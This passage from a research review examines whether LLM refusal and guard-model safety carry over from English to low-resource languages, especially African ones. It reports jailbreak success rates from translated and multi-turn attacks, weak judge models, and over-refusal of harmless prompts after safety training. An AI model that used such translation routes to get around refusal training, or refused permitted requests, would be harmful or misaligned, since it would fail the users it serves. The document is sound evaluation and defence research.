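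| Akan | Ghana | 94.70 | 97.92 | 313 of 313 |
| Swahili | Kenya | 93.30 | 96.99 | 435 of 435 |
| Zulu | South Africa | 82.85 | 96.35 | 318 of 344 |
| Xhosa | South Africa | 69.68 | 95.26 | 263 of 391 |
| Hausa | Nigeria | 66.37 | 93.31 | 278 of 468 |
| Luganda | Uganda | 62.08 | 94.49 | 74 of 166 |
| Yoruba | Nigeria | 54.32 | 92.37 | 144 of 317 |
| Nyanja | Malawi | 48.61 | 93.02 | 39 of 144 |
| Igbo | Nigeria | 42.62 | 92.36 | 98 of 388 |

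The Hausa conversations were of good quality, but the average Hausa policy fell below the threshold. In Swahili, both the conversations and the policies passed easily. Onuoha and colleagues call this a controlled comparison because every language went through the same steps. They think it shows that the same process can produce better data for some languages than for others.

They also say that the makers kept and released the Hausa material despite its low score. This is only partly right, because the 66.37 is an average from before filtering. Abdullahi and colleagues then removed every test pair in which the policy or the conversation scored below 70, which eliminated 190 of the 468 Hausa pairs and none of the Swahili pairs. But they scored only the test data, because scoring was expensive. The 1,656 Hausa training examples were released without being scored, and if they fail at the same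 rate, about 670 of them are below the threshold. The criticism therefore applies much more to the training data than to the test data.

The comparison is also less controlled than described in the audit. Google Translate produced the Swahili texts from queries about Kenya and the Hausa texts from queries about Nigeria, so the source texts differed. Scores grouped by country, with all three Nigerian languages below 70 and both Ghanaian ones around 95. Differences between the countries' policies, such as length or vocabulary, may explain part of the gap between Hausa and Swahili.

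The scores may be unreliable in some languages. Ewe has the best policy score, but no Ewe speaker checked it. When the policies were in English, guard models made more mistakes on Ewe conversations than on any others, with an error rate of 41%, compared with 19% for Swahili. The models may simply be bad at Ewe, as Abdullahi and colleagues suggest, but a scorer with the same weakness would also overlook translation errors.

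Weak translations can distort a test's results. Abdullahi and colleagues ran each guard model on African-language conversations twice, once with the policy in English and once with it translated into the conversation's language. They measured F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a model misses violations or raises false alarms. With translated policies, the F1 of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b dropped from 81 to 52, while DynaGuard's rose from 68 to 75. Only the language of the policy had changed, so gpt-oss-safeguard-120b was either worse at reading rules in African languages or misled by bad translations, and the results don't show which. Some of the per-language samples are also very small. Nyanja had the highest error rate with translated policies, 44%, but only 39 test pairs.

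### When the judge is also unreliable

Many tests of refusal use a second language model to judge the replies. If that model is weak in the language being tested, the results will be misleading even if the prompts are perfect.

Akinode and colleagues measured this in TukaBench. They put the same 50 harmful prompts to five models in six African languages, which produced 1,500 replies. Three native speakers labelled each reply as a harmful answer, a refusal or a "deflection", an off-target reply that is neither. The table shows how often each of three judge models matched the speakers' majority label.

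| Judge | Swahili | Hausa | Nyanja | Yoruba | Igbo | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.8% | 69.5% | 66.1% | 60.6% | 57.8% | 57.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 | 75.3% | 75.7% | 71.2% | 67.3% | 64.7% | 62.6% |
| Opus 5 | 72.0% | 73.6% | 67.6% | 69.0% | 67.1% | 60.1% |

The audit quotes the 69.4% figure for GPT-4.1 in Hausa but doesn't count it as agreement between annotators, because it compares a model with people. With GPT-4.1 as judge, Hausa scores ten points lower than Swahili, but with the other two judges it scores the same or slightly higher. Amharic scores lowest with all three judges, possibly because it is the only one of these languages with a non-Latin script. The study has no comparable figure for English, so it can't show how much less reliable these judges are outside English.

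A weak judge can hide a difference between languages. The native speakers found harmful answers in 34% of GPT-5.2's replies to the 50 prompts in Hausa and 16% in Swahili. When GPT-4.1 judged the same model on the 343 prompts from Nigeria, the rates were 9.6% in Hausa and 10.8% in Swahili. The absolute rates aren't comparable because the two sets of prompts differ in size and may differ in difficulty. But the rate was about twice as high in Hausa as in Swahili when native speakers judged the replies, and nearly the same in both languages when GPT-4.1 did.

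Deflections also keep the ASR down without being refusals. Averaged over the models, the ASR in TukaBench was similar in English (15.8%) and the African languages (17.2%), but refusals fell from 78.1% in English to 62.7% in the African languages, and deflections rose from 6.1% to 20.1%. Azime and colleagues found the same in AfriGuard, where models often failed to help with a harmful request only because their reply was garbled.

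Some of this can be fixed by training on the missing languages. An existing refusal detector with no African languages in its training data scored below 70 F1 on African-language replies, while one that Azime and colleagues trained on AfriGuard scored above 90. The test replies also came from AfriGuard, which gave the new detector an advantage, so it may do less well on other data.

### Does resource level predict the gaps?

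In the audit, only provenance and access get steadily worse as a language's resource level falls, from French through Swahili to Hausa. Harm coverage is clearly worst in Hausa but equal in French and Swahili. Annotator agreement and reuse are both worst in Swahili, though Swahili has native data on misinformation, which French lacks.

Some of these exceptions reflect what local researchers choose to work on. The Swahili misinformation data, for example, exists because of an election. Mustafa and Wu distinguish between a shortage of text, a shortage of tests and a shortage of institutions that can produce them. A language's share of Common Crawl measures only the shortage of text. UbuntuGuard offers similar evidence, since Akan and Ewe have far better translation scores than Hausa, one of the most widely spoken languages in Africa.

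The audit can't show whether any difference between Hausa and Swahili is due to resource level or to something particular to either language, because it has only one language at each level. The classification is also partly circular. Swahili is low-resource by the usual Common Crawl cut-offs, but Onuoha and colleagues call it mid-resource because more datasets exist for it, and then report that its data is in several respects better than Hausa's.

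Their ratings also need some caution because one person rated each slice, although the team reviewed doubtful cases together. Mustafa and Wu's ratings, made in much the same way, were hard for a second person to reproduce. The audit's counts of files and published scores are much more reliable than its labels of "moderate" or "severe".

The sample is also incomplete. The team found datasets by following citations and running targeted searches, and they expect to have missed some. Krasnodębska and colleagues found more than twice as many datasets that include French as the audit did. GSMA, the mobile operators' industry body, released its *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* just before the audit appeared. It contains 4,216 adversarial tests from a public competition. According to tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages*, participants wrote their attacks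 in Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and five other African languages. The audit's blank entries therefore mean that one team had found no data by mid-2026, and data may already exist for some of them.

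## Does refusal learned mainly in English hold in other languages?

If models refuse less often in languages with little data than in English, the lack of data probably matters. The first large tests, all from 2023, found that models did refuse less often in those languages, often by a wide margin. Newer results are much more mixed. Some models now refuse about as reliably in dozens of other languages as in English, some fail to refuse far more often when prompts are translated, and one does worse in English than in most other languages.

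### The tests of 2023

*All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) introduced XSafety, a test with the same 2,800 prompts in ten widely spoken languages. Most of the prompts came from a Chinese safety test. The team removed sentences specific to China, ran the rest through Google Translate and paid professional translators to proofread the results twice. They avoided the well-known prompt sets from OpenAI and Anthropic because models might have been trained on them.

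Deng and colleagues built MultiJail mostly from Anthropic's transcripts, so a model could have trained on some of its prompts in English. The model would then refuse those prompts more easily in English than in translation. But native speakers translated all 315 prompts into nine languages, and a second group checked a sample, so the translations are probably better than in most tests of the time.

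The third test used AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions in English. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated the instructions into 12 languages with Google Translate and labelled GPT-4's answers by hand.

All three tests used plain translated requests, although some of XSafety's prompts were adversarial. The table shows how often the models answered harmfully. Bengali has its own column because it is the only language outside the high-resource group that all three tests include.

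| Test | Model | English | Average of other languages | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSafety | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.0% | 15.9% | 37.4% |
| XSafety | PaLM-2 (Google) | 10.3% | 18.7% | 21.9% |
| XSafety | LLaMA-2-Chat (Meta) | 14.6% | 23.6% | not tested |
| XSafety | Vicuna (open model) | 6.0% | 33.4% | 81.6% |
| MultiJail | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.6% | 10.2% | 28.3% |
| MultiJail | GPT-4 | 1.0% | 6.0% | 12.7% |
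| AdvBench | GPT-4 | 1.0% | 15.6% | 13.3% |

In every row, the rate in English was below the average of the other languages. Scoring errors can't explain the whole gap. Two people labelled a sample of GPT-3.5 Turbo's XSafety answers in eight languages and judged 2.3% of the English answers unsafe, compared with an average of 8.5% in the other seven languages. The automatic judge's figures were 2.0% and 10.4%, a gap of 8.4 percentage points instead of 6.2.

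XSafety measures more than refusal, however. It includes statements from people in distress and multiple-choice questions about physical dangers, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did worst on the multiple-choice questions. A model that answers these incorrectly may lack the knowledge in the language of the question, and more examples of refusals wouldn't help with that.

The link with resource level was also weaker than it looks from the averages. On MultiJail, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers rose from 4.3% in high-resource languages to 11.3% in medium-resource and 14.9% in low-resource ones. But Bengali accounts for most of the low-resource figure. The other two, Swahili and Javanese, averaged only about 8%, below the medium-resource average. GPT-4's results on AdvBench followed resource level more closely. Its rate of harmful answers was 53% in Zulu, 43% in Scots Gaelic, 29% in Hmong and 16% in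 Guarani, and no higher than 13.3% in any of the eight better-resourced languages.

The often-quoted figure of 79% from that study counts a request as successful if GPT-4 answered it harmfully in any of the four low-resource languages. It measures what an attacker could achieve by trying all four. The success rate in each individual language was much lower.

These results fit mismatched generalization, in which a model can understand a language that its safety training hardly covered. Yong and colleagues offered that explanation but wrote that they had shown only how the failure happens, not why, because OpenAI had not disclosed what GPT-4 trained on. When Wang and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 Turbo to think in English before replying in the user's language, its unsafe answers fell from 16.8% to 9.7%, averaged over four languages and three kinds of harm. The drop was large in Russian (13.0%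 to 2.7%) but small in Japanese (23.7% to 20.3%). The model had apparently learned to refuse many of these requests but failed to apply what it had learned in the user's language.

### Did plain translation stop working?

In May 2026, Marx and Dunaiski reported that refusal mostly held in languages other than English. They gave seven commercial models MultiJail prompts in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, Zulu and Xhosa. Only DeepSeek-V3 answered more than 10% of the prompts harmfully in any language, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. They compared this with a rate of 83% for GPT-3.5 Turbo in Swahili, which they attributed to a 2023 test by Deng and colleagues.

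That comparison is almost certainly wrong. Deng and colleagues reported that plain requests in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese drew harmful answers 14.92% of the time on average, so the three rates add up to 44.76. Bengali alone was 28.25%, so Swahili can't have been above about 16.5%. The 83% fits another part of the study, where the team added a jailbreak instruction to each prompt and got harmful answers 72% of the time even in English. On plain requests, the drop in Swahili since 2023 may be small, and for DeepSeek-V3 there may have been none.

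The new sample is also very small. Marx and Dunaiski machine-translated 314 prompts and kept only the 47 that came through nearly intact. DeepSeek-V3's 17.4% in Zulu amounts to about eight harmful answers. The difference between languages wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.089), but a real difference could easily go undetected with so few prompts, and every model had its lowest rate of harmful answers in English.

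*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) provides better evidence of change. It tested six models in ten languages using AdvBench, so its results for GPT-4o can be compared with those for GPT-4 from 2023. The rate of harmful answers fell from 13.3% to 0.8% in Bengali, from 3.7% to 0.2% in Arabic and from 2.7% to 0.2% in Chinese. GPT-4o gave no harmful answers in Swahili or Telugu. Some of the improvement may come from the scoring, since people labelled GPT-4's answers and GPT-4o judged its own. AdvBench had also been public for two years by then, and OpenAI may have trained on it. But GPT-4o also did fairly well on HarmBench, with harmful-answer rates between 3% and 8% in all ten languages.

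The improvement was far from universal. On HarmBench, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 6% of the English prompts, 54% of the Bengali ones and 50% of the Telugu ones. Anyone can download that model and build a product on it, so its failures matter even if the largest companies have fixed theirs.

Overall figures for newer commercial models don't show whether refusal holds across languages. The summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports high rates of harmless answers to single harmful requests, but doesn't break them down by language. If nine in ten test prompts were in English, a model could fail on a tenth of the others and its overall rate would drop by only one percentage point.

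### Long conversations fail in English too

Marx and Dunaiski found many more failures in longer conversations, where a user approaches a harmful goal over several messages. They replayed 55 such conversations with each model.

| Language | Range across seven models | Average |
|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7–83.6% | 72.7% |
| Afrikaans | 60.0–78.2% | 69.4% |
| Swahili | 41.8–70.9% | 62.3% |
| Zulu | 21.8–58.2% | 49.1% |
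| Xhosa | 21.8–58.2% | 45.7% |

On average, the models held up worst in English, so a shortage of examples in African languages is unlikely to be the main cause. Their training more likely lacked multi-turn conversations like these, in English as well as in the African languages. The interviews with dataset makers showed that most red-teaming sets contain only single requests.

The table doesn't show that models are safer in Swahili than in English, though. The conversations came from a collection of jailbreaks that had already worked in English, so they were bound to succeed often in that language. Marx and Dunaiski also saw more irrelevant and garbled replies in Zulu and Xhosa, and they attributed the lower rates in those languages to poor translation.

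To test the effect of poor translation, they asked native speakers to correct the opening message and continue the conversation. The rate of harmful answers rose by about 12 points in both Xhosa and Zulu, which they took as confirmation. But it rose by 15 points in English, where there was nothing to translate. People who can adapt to a model's replies are better at getting harmful answers than a fixed script, and that could explain the whole increase. The human testers also used only three of the seven models and left out Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most resistant one overall, which would raise their average in any language. Poor translation may well have mattered, but this experiment can't separate its effect from those of adaptive testers and the choice of models.

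All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so they were already old when the paper appeared. The results don't show how the best models of late 2026 handle long conversations.

### Do jailbreaks reverse the order of the languages?

Atil and colleagues also compared direct requests with jailbreaks. They concluded that in languages with more resources, models are safer against direct requests but more vulnerable to jailbreaks. The table gives the rates of harmful answers on HarmBench for direct requests and then for one of the two jailbreaks they tried.

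| Model | English (direct / jailbreak) | Swahili | Bengali | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5% / 99.0% | 17.0% / 72.5% | 44.5% / 85.5% | 47.5% / 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.0% / 99.5% | 39.5% / 83.0% | 15.5% / 88.0% | 35.5% / 71.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% / 94.5% | 45.0% / 81.0% | 54.0% / 72.5% | 50.0% / 60.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5% / 47.5% | 33.0% / 85.5% | 38.0% / 87.5% | 49.5% / 81.5% |
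| GPT-4o | 4.0% / 15.0% | 5.5% / 37.5% | 8.0% / 82.0% | 4.0% / 38.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0% / 0.0% | 6.0% / 47.5% | 1.5% / 13.0% | 2.5% / 16.0% |

The reversal is clear in the three smaller models, which refused nearly every direct request in English but almost none after the jailbreak. In Telugu, the jailbreak made much less difference. Atil and colleagues suggest that a jailbreak works only if the model can understand it, and these models understand English best.

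For the three larger models, this jailbreak had the opposite effect. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted it completely in English but answered harmfully nearly half the time in Swahili. GPT-4o answered harmfully 15% of the time in English and 82% of the time in Bengali, even though it had refused direct requests about equally well in both. A model that refuses direct requests equally well in two languages can therefore still be much easier to jailbreak in one of them.

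One possible reason is that companies train their models to resist jailbreaks mainly in English. That would fit the Frontier Model Forum's statement that safety training rarely happens in other languages, but neither company has published the data that would confirm this explanation. For comparison, the other jailbreak worked on GPT-4o about equally well in every language tested, with success rates between 44% and 65%.

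### Matched prompts in 60 languages

Most of these tests cover about ten languages, and a difference in results between two languages may come from how the prompts were translated. In October 2026, *How I Aligned Your Model* introduced MSafeTemp, a dataset intended to provide closely matched prompts in many more languages.

The researchers started with 200 English prompts from HarmBench. A language model replaced the few words that made each prompt harmful with labelled blanks. In a request from the training half of the dataset to justify not hiring women over 35, for example, the blanks would stand for the group and the trait. The model then translated the sentence around the blanks and filled them in directly in the new language. A second model checked that the result was still harmful, made sense and kept the original structure. Each original prompt has three wordings per language and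 up to five sets of words for the blanks, so it can yield up to 15 harmful prompts in each language. Filling the same blanks with innocent words gives harmless prompts with almost identical phrasing, which test for over-refusal. A smaller set covers culture by filling the blanks with local names and events.

The matched English prompts went through the same steps except translation, so they are a fairer baseline than the original HarmBench prompts used in the paper's main comparison. Between the original and translated prompts, Olmo-3.1-32B rises from 0% to 13.7% and Llama-3.3-70B falls from 13.0% to 5.3%. With the matched English prompts as the baseline, Olmo starts at 0.2% and Llama at 8.0%, so Llama's fall is much smaller.

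| Model | Harmful answers, English | Harmful answers, translated | Harmless prompts refused, English | Harmless prompts refused, all languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.3% | 0.4% | 4.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.2% | 0.4% | 36.3% | 31.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.3% | 1.9% | 33.0% | 25.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.0% | 4.2% | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.0% | 5.3% | 0.7% | 7.7% |
| Apertus-8B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 20.9% | 10.2% |
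| Apertus-70B | 5.3% | 13.0% | 15.2% | 5.3% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.2% | 13.7% | 11.7% | 4.6% |

Qwen3.5-27B had the best result, giving harmful answers to at most 1.2% of the harmful prompts in any language while refusing few harmless ones. So a model can refuse plain requests almost equally well in 60 languages. GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, had equally low rates of harmful answers but refused about a third of the harmless prompts. GPT-OSS-20B is from the same family as the model that judged the answers, which may have helped its score.

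The last four rows are more informative when we read the two kinds of error together. Outside English, Olmo and the two older Apertus models give more harmful answers but also refuse fewer harmless prompts, so they are less inclined to refuse anything. Llama is more cautious in many other languages than in English. In Dutch, for example, it gives almost no harmful answers but refuses 28% of harmless prompts, compared with almost none in English. Its low average therefore doesn't mean that it is better at recognizing harm in other languages.

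Llama's rates also vary widely around its average. It does worse in 15 of the 59 other languages than in English, with rates of 16.0% in Yoruba, 15.7% in Nepali and 14.5% in Japanese. Japanese has a great deal of text on the web, so the amount of text available in a language can't fully explain the differences.

The researchers repeated the comparison with 500 other seed prompts, nearly all of them jailbreak-style, in 44 languages. Olmo's rate rose from 2.8% on the original English prompts to 10.7% in translation, and Apertus-70B's rose from 3.2% to 14.2%, while Llama again did slightly worse in English. Gemma's rate rose from 0.8% to 3.2%, reversing the direction of its earlier gap, so a small gap on one set of prompts does not necessarily hold on another.

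The measured over-refusal rates are probably too high for every model, since human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the labels on the "harmless" prompts. Two other judge models also labeled fewer answers harmful than the main one did. They mostly confirmed the direction of the language gap, but only for Apertus-8B and an older Llama model. Nobody has rechecked Olmo's answers with other judge models.

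### Olmo, where the data are public

Alibaba, OpenAI, Google and Meta haven't released the training data for the models in this test, so outsiders can't compare that data with the models' failures.

Olmo's developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the model's weights, training data and code, and *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the team assembled the data. Apertus is equally open, but Olmo has the largest gap between English and other languages, so it is the better case to examine.

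*Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) breaks down the preference data for the Olmo 3 models by category. The safety category has 26,706 pairs (10.3% of the total), which teach a model to decline dangerous requests and to answer safe questions that contain alarming words. A separate multilingual category has 6,500 pairs (2.5%) from Aya, a general collection. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces part of the Olmo team's own list, which includes a safety set, CoCoNot, with 10,957 examples for SFT and 2,203 pairs for DPO.

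The safety and multilingual data are in separate categories, which suggests that most of the safety examples are in English. But neither breakdown gives the language of those examples. To confirm it, someone would have to run a language detector over the released files, which would not take long.

Olmo's failures are at least consistent with English-heavy safety data. It gave harmful answers to 2.4% of the prompts in French, 2.5% in Spanish and 3.0% in Chinese, compared with 25.8% in Albanian, 25.1% in Bengali and 24.4% in Greek. If the safety data are almost all English, refusal carried over well to French but much less to Albanian. Olmo can process Albanian well enough to give harmful answers to about a quarter of the prompts, so its failures there aren't simply due to an inability to process the language.

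Even if a count found no Albanian in the safety data, that wouldn't prove its absence caused the failures. Olmo's pretraining data probably also contained much less Albanian than French, and either shortage could make the model worse at recognizing a harmful request. Adding safety examples tests the cause better, and the MSafeTemp team did this with a smaller Olmo model and others.

### How a bad translation can look like safety

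A reply that is neither harmful nor a refusal makes a model look safer than it is, as in the African-language tests. Bad translation can produce such replies. In tests by Yong and colleagues, for example, GPT-4 treated the word "script" in a request for malicious code as the script of a play.

Their results for GPT-4 show how much this matters, because they report refusals and unclear answers separately.

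| Language | Harmful | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |

GPT-4 refused only 4.6% of harmful requests in Hmong, compared with 45.2% in Scots Gaelic. It still gave harmful answers less often in Hmong, because most of its responses were nonsense, or identified the language or translated the request instead of answering it. Of the Hmong responses that were clearly either harmful or refusals, 86% were harmful. A better model with the same safety training might give harmful answers to many of the requests that GPT-4 answered with nonsense.

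The same thing may be happening in newer tests. Olmo gave harmful answers to only 7.8% of the Amharic prompts in MSafeTemp, a third of its rate in Greek. But it refused less than 1% of the harmless Amharic prompts, so caution doesn't explain the low rate. Atil and colleagues label garbled replies as invalid rather than unsafe, which makes their rates for Swahili and Telugu look better than they should.

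Bad translation could also make a model look less safe, because a clumsily translated prompt may be clear enough to answer but no longer resemble anything the model learned to refuse. The 2023 results show little sign of this in Bengali. The same version of GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 12.7% of MultiJail's human-translated prompts and 13.3% of AdvBench's machine-translated ones. However, the two datasets' prompts differed, and machine translation is much worse in some other languages.

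Different methods can also produce very different rates for similar models. On the original English HarmBench prompts, Llama 3.1 70B gave harmful answers 13.5% of the time in Atil and colleagues' test, and Llama 3.3 70B did so 13.0% of the time in MSafeTemp's. However, the rates were 38% and 14% in Bengali, and 33% and 10.5% in Swahili. The newer model may have improved, but the two teams also used different translated prompts and judges. A single rate for a low-resource language could easily be off by a factor of two or three.

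Human checks are scarcest in the languages where they would help most. Atil and colleagues had native speakers verify a sample of answers in most of their languages but had not found anyone for Swahili. Reviewers checked MSafeTemp's prompts in 11 languages, none of them African or South Asian. They rated the naturalness of the wording 4.4 out of 5 on average. Greek had the lowest score, 3.4, from a single reviewer. Olmo still gave harmful answers to a quarter of the Greek prompts, so awkward wording did not prevent harmful answers there.

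## Does adding other languages to the training data close the gap?

Krasnodębska and colleagues trained a large model and a small one several times each, on different mixes of the 12 European languages in their RefusEU dataset, and got opposite results from the two.

### The RefusEU experiment

The team started with versions of two Llama models (8 billion and 70 billion weights) that other people had altered to remove the refusal direction. On RefusEU's test prompts, these versions gave harmful answers 59% and 68% of the time. The team then retrained each model with DPO on four mixes, with 2,889 pairs for every language in a mix. The table shows the average ASR in six high-resource languages (English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese) and six lower-resource languages (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian).

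| Training mix | Pairs | 8B, high / lower | 70B, high / lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0 | 59.77% / 58.99% | 67.17% / 68.69% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.76% / 3.29% | 1.17% / 9.06% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.56% / 3.85% | 0.59% / 5.18% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.36% / 2.89% | 1.17% / 2.86% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 1.06% / 5.98% | 0.17% / 0.77% |

Training on English alone cut the 70B model's attack success rate (ASR) in the lower-resource languages from 69% to 9%. The remaining successful attacks were concentrated in Slovenian (19.8% ASR) and Slovak (13.5%), while Polish and Czech were at 2% to 3%. Training on the full mix removed nearly all of these.

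In the paper's table, the full mix gave the 8B model the worst result of the four in the lower-resource languages, although according to the text this mix had the lowest ASR at both sizes.

The 8B model also often replied in the wrong language. After English-only training, it matched the prompt's language only about half the time for the lower-resource languages, and 23% of the time for Slovak. A refusal in English counts as safe, but it may be no use to someone who reads only Slovak. The 70B model almost always replied in the right language. The two starting models also came from different sources, so they may differ in more than size.

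The 70B model's improvement could come from the amount of data rather than the variety of languages, because the full mix has 12 times as many pairs as the English one. To separate the two, someone could spread 2,889 pairs over the 12 languages, about 240 in each, or train on 34,668 English pairs. The team ran neither test. Going from English alone to the high-resource mix of six languages multiplied the data by six and lowered the ASR in the lower-resource languages from 9.06% to 5.18%. Adding the six lower-resource languages only doubled the data, yet the ASR fell to 0.77%. This suggests that the languages themselves matter, at least for this model.

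This is only a hint because the team reports one run per mix, and single results can be erratic. For example, the 70B model trained without English gave harmful answers to 8.25% of Polish prompts, although its data included 2,889 Polish pairs. The version trained only on English gave them to 2.12%.

The team did not test for over-refusal, even though every chosen answer in RefusEU is a refusal. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than one percentage point, but such tests contain few questions that sound dangerous. The models could also refuse before they were altered, so retraining may have restored an old ability, which is probably easier than teaching a new one.

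### Training on one language at a time

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on each language separately, which avoids the problem of quantity. The averages in the third column below come from their full grid of results.

| Training language | ASR in that language | Average ASR in the other 11 | ASR in that language after training on English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
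| French | 1.1% | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| German | 1.2% | 6.2% | 1.7% |
| Polish | 3.4% | 8.6% | 2.0% |
| Spanish | 0.8% | 8.9% | 0.4% |
| Czech | 1.2% | 8.9% | 2.4% |
| Italian | 4.7% | 11.4% | 2.9% |
| Slovenian | 1.6% | 11.6% | 2.1% |
| Slovak | 5.0% | 11.7% | 3.6% |
| Portuguese | 4.9% | 12.1% | 0.4% |
| Lithuanian | 5.0% | 16.0% | 3.4% |
| Latvian | 8.1% | 22.0% | 6.2% |

In seven of the 11 other languages, training on English pairs worked better than training on pairs in the language itself. Even in Latvian, the model refused more reliably after training on English than after training on Latvian. Replies in English explain little of this difference, since in five of the seven languages the two versions of the model replied in the right language about equally often.

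Training also transferred much better from English to Latvian than in the other direction. The attack success rate was 6% in Latvian after training on English, but 35% in English after training on Latvian.

The team concludes that refusal carries over better between related languages, but only some pairs support this. Training on either Spanish or Portuguese brought the ASR in the other to about 2%. Latvian is Lithuanian's closest living relative, yet training on it left an ASR of 18% in Lithuanian, compared with 3.4% after training on English. How well the model knows the training language may matter more than how closely the languages are related.

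The quality of the pairs alone does not seem to explain how well each language transferred. A reviewer read machine translations of 100 pairs per language and judged the rejected answer dangerous in 93 of the English pairs, but in only 63 of the Latvian pairs and 63 of the French ones. A pair with a harmless rejected answer teaches a model less about what to avoid, yet French transferred nearly as well as English.

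### Training in 44 languages

*How I Aligned Your Model* describes training on a much larger scale. The researchers expanded 2,000 English prompts from WildGuardMix into 44 languages with the template method they used for their test set. They paired the harmful prompts with refusals and the matched harmless prompts with helpful answers. Ordinary instructions made up nearly three quarters of the SFT mix. After SFT, they ran DPO on pairs of answers sampled from the model itself.

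Unlike RefusEU, this training started from finished models with their refusals intact. The table shows averages over the 60 languages of the HarmBench-based test, and scores on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Model | Harmful answers, before / after | Harmless prompts refused, before / after | GSM8K, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% / 2.9% | 2.7% / 19.8% | 83.0% / 76.2% |
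| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% / 2.0% | 4.5% / 5.3% | 84.0% / 68.5% |
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% / 1.4% | 10.3% / 6.3% | 63.3% / 51.4% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% / 1.3% | 23.2% / 6.0% | 80.2% / 72.4% |

Olmo-3-7B changed the most. In languages other than English, SFT cut its harmful answers from 21.5% to 4.3% but raised its refusals of harmless prompts from 2.7% to 28.4%. DPO then lowered these rates to 2.9% and 19.8%. In English, Olmo gave few harmful answers even before the training, and its refusals of harmless prompts stayed at about 10%. As a result, it went from refusing harmless prompts more often in English than in other languages to refusing them less often in English.

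In Swahili, an extreme case, Olmo's rate of harmful answers fell from 20.3% to 1.0%, but its refusals of harmless prompts rose from almost none to 45%. As in the earlier tests with MSafeTemp, disputed "harmless" labels probably inflate the over-refusal figures. In a check on Apertus and Llama, most of the over-refusal that SFT had added disappeared when the team counted only outright refusals, not hedged or partial answers. The team did not run that check on Olmo.

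The researchers suspect that the quality of their ordinary instruction data caused the losses in mathematics, which may have little to do with safety or languages. One comparison supports this. The pretrained Apertus v1.5 model scored 67.6% on GSM8K before any SFT, 66.8% after SFT on the safety data alone, and 58.0% after SFT on the full mix. In the older Apertus, though, each kind of SFT lowered the score by about five points.

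### Languages left out of training

The test included 16 languages that were absent from the safety data. Llama's rate of harmful answers fell from 16.0% to 2.1% in these languages, almost the same drop as in the 43 trained languages other than English (16.0% to 2.0%). Apertus-8B went from 11.0% to 2.3% in the new languages and from 10.2% to 1.1% in the trained ones. Olmo ended at 3.3% in the new languages and 2.8% in the trained ones.

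Many of the 16 languages have a close relative among the 44. For example, Bosnian is very similar to Croatian and Serbian, and Galician to Portuguese. But similarity between languages can't be the whole explanation, because Basque has no known living relatives and Apertus-8B's rate in Basque still fell from 13.7% to 1.7%.

The clearest exceptions are African languages. Apertus-8B still gave harmful answers to 6.9% of prompts in Hausa and 9.7% in Zulu, which were absent from the training data, but to only 1.2% to 1.4% in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba, which were included. This is some of the best evidence that training examples in a language can help, though it comes from five languages and one model. The improvement in Yoruba also came with a rise in over-refusal from zero to 27%.

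Including examples in a language did not always help. Olmo-3-7B's rate of harmful answers in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1% after training on data that included Amharic, and the model refused none of the harmless Amharic prompts. Its earlier replies may have been too garbled to be harmful, and training may have made them usable.

The team's results show that a large multilingual set works and that refusal spreads beyond the languages in it. The team did not train a model on the same safety data in English only, so it is unclear how much of the improvement English alone could have produced.

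### Why did an earlier attempt do so badly?

Shen, Tan and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *The Language Barrier* (2024). They trained the base Llama 2 7B model on Anthropic's preference data, translated into several languages. They then tested it in five high-resource languages and five low-resource ones: Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Urdu and Halh, a form of Mongolian.

| Training | Harmful rate, high-resource | Harmful rate, low-resource |
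|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| SFT on translated data | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| RLHF on translated data | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

The gap between the two groups was only three points before any safety training but widened to 13 points after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), even though the data were balanced across languages. Training on one low-resource language at a time barely reduced harmful answers in any language, including the one used for training.

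The RLHF result stems directly from the reward model (the preference model in RLHF), which picked the better of two replies 63.3% of the time in the high-resource languages but only 49.4% of the time in the low-resource ones. The second figure is no better than chance, so the reward model's scores in the low-resource languages couldn't guide the language model towards refusing.

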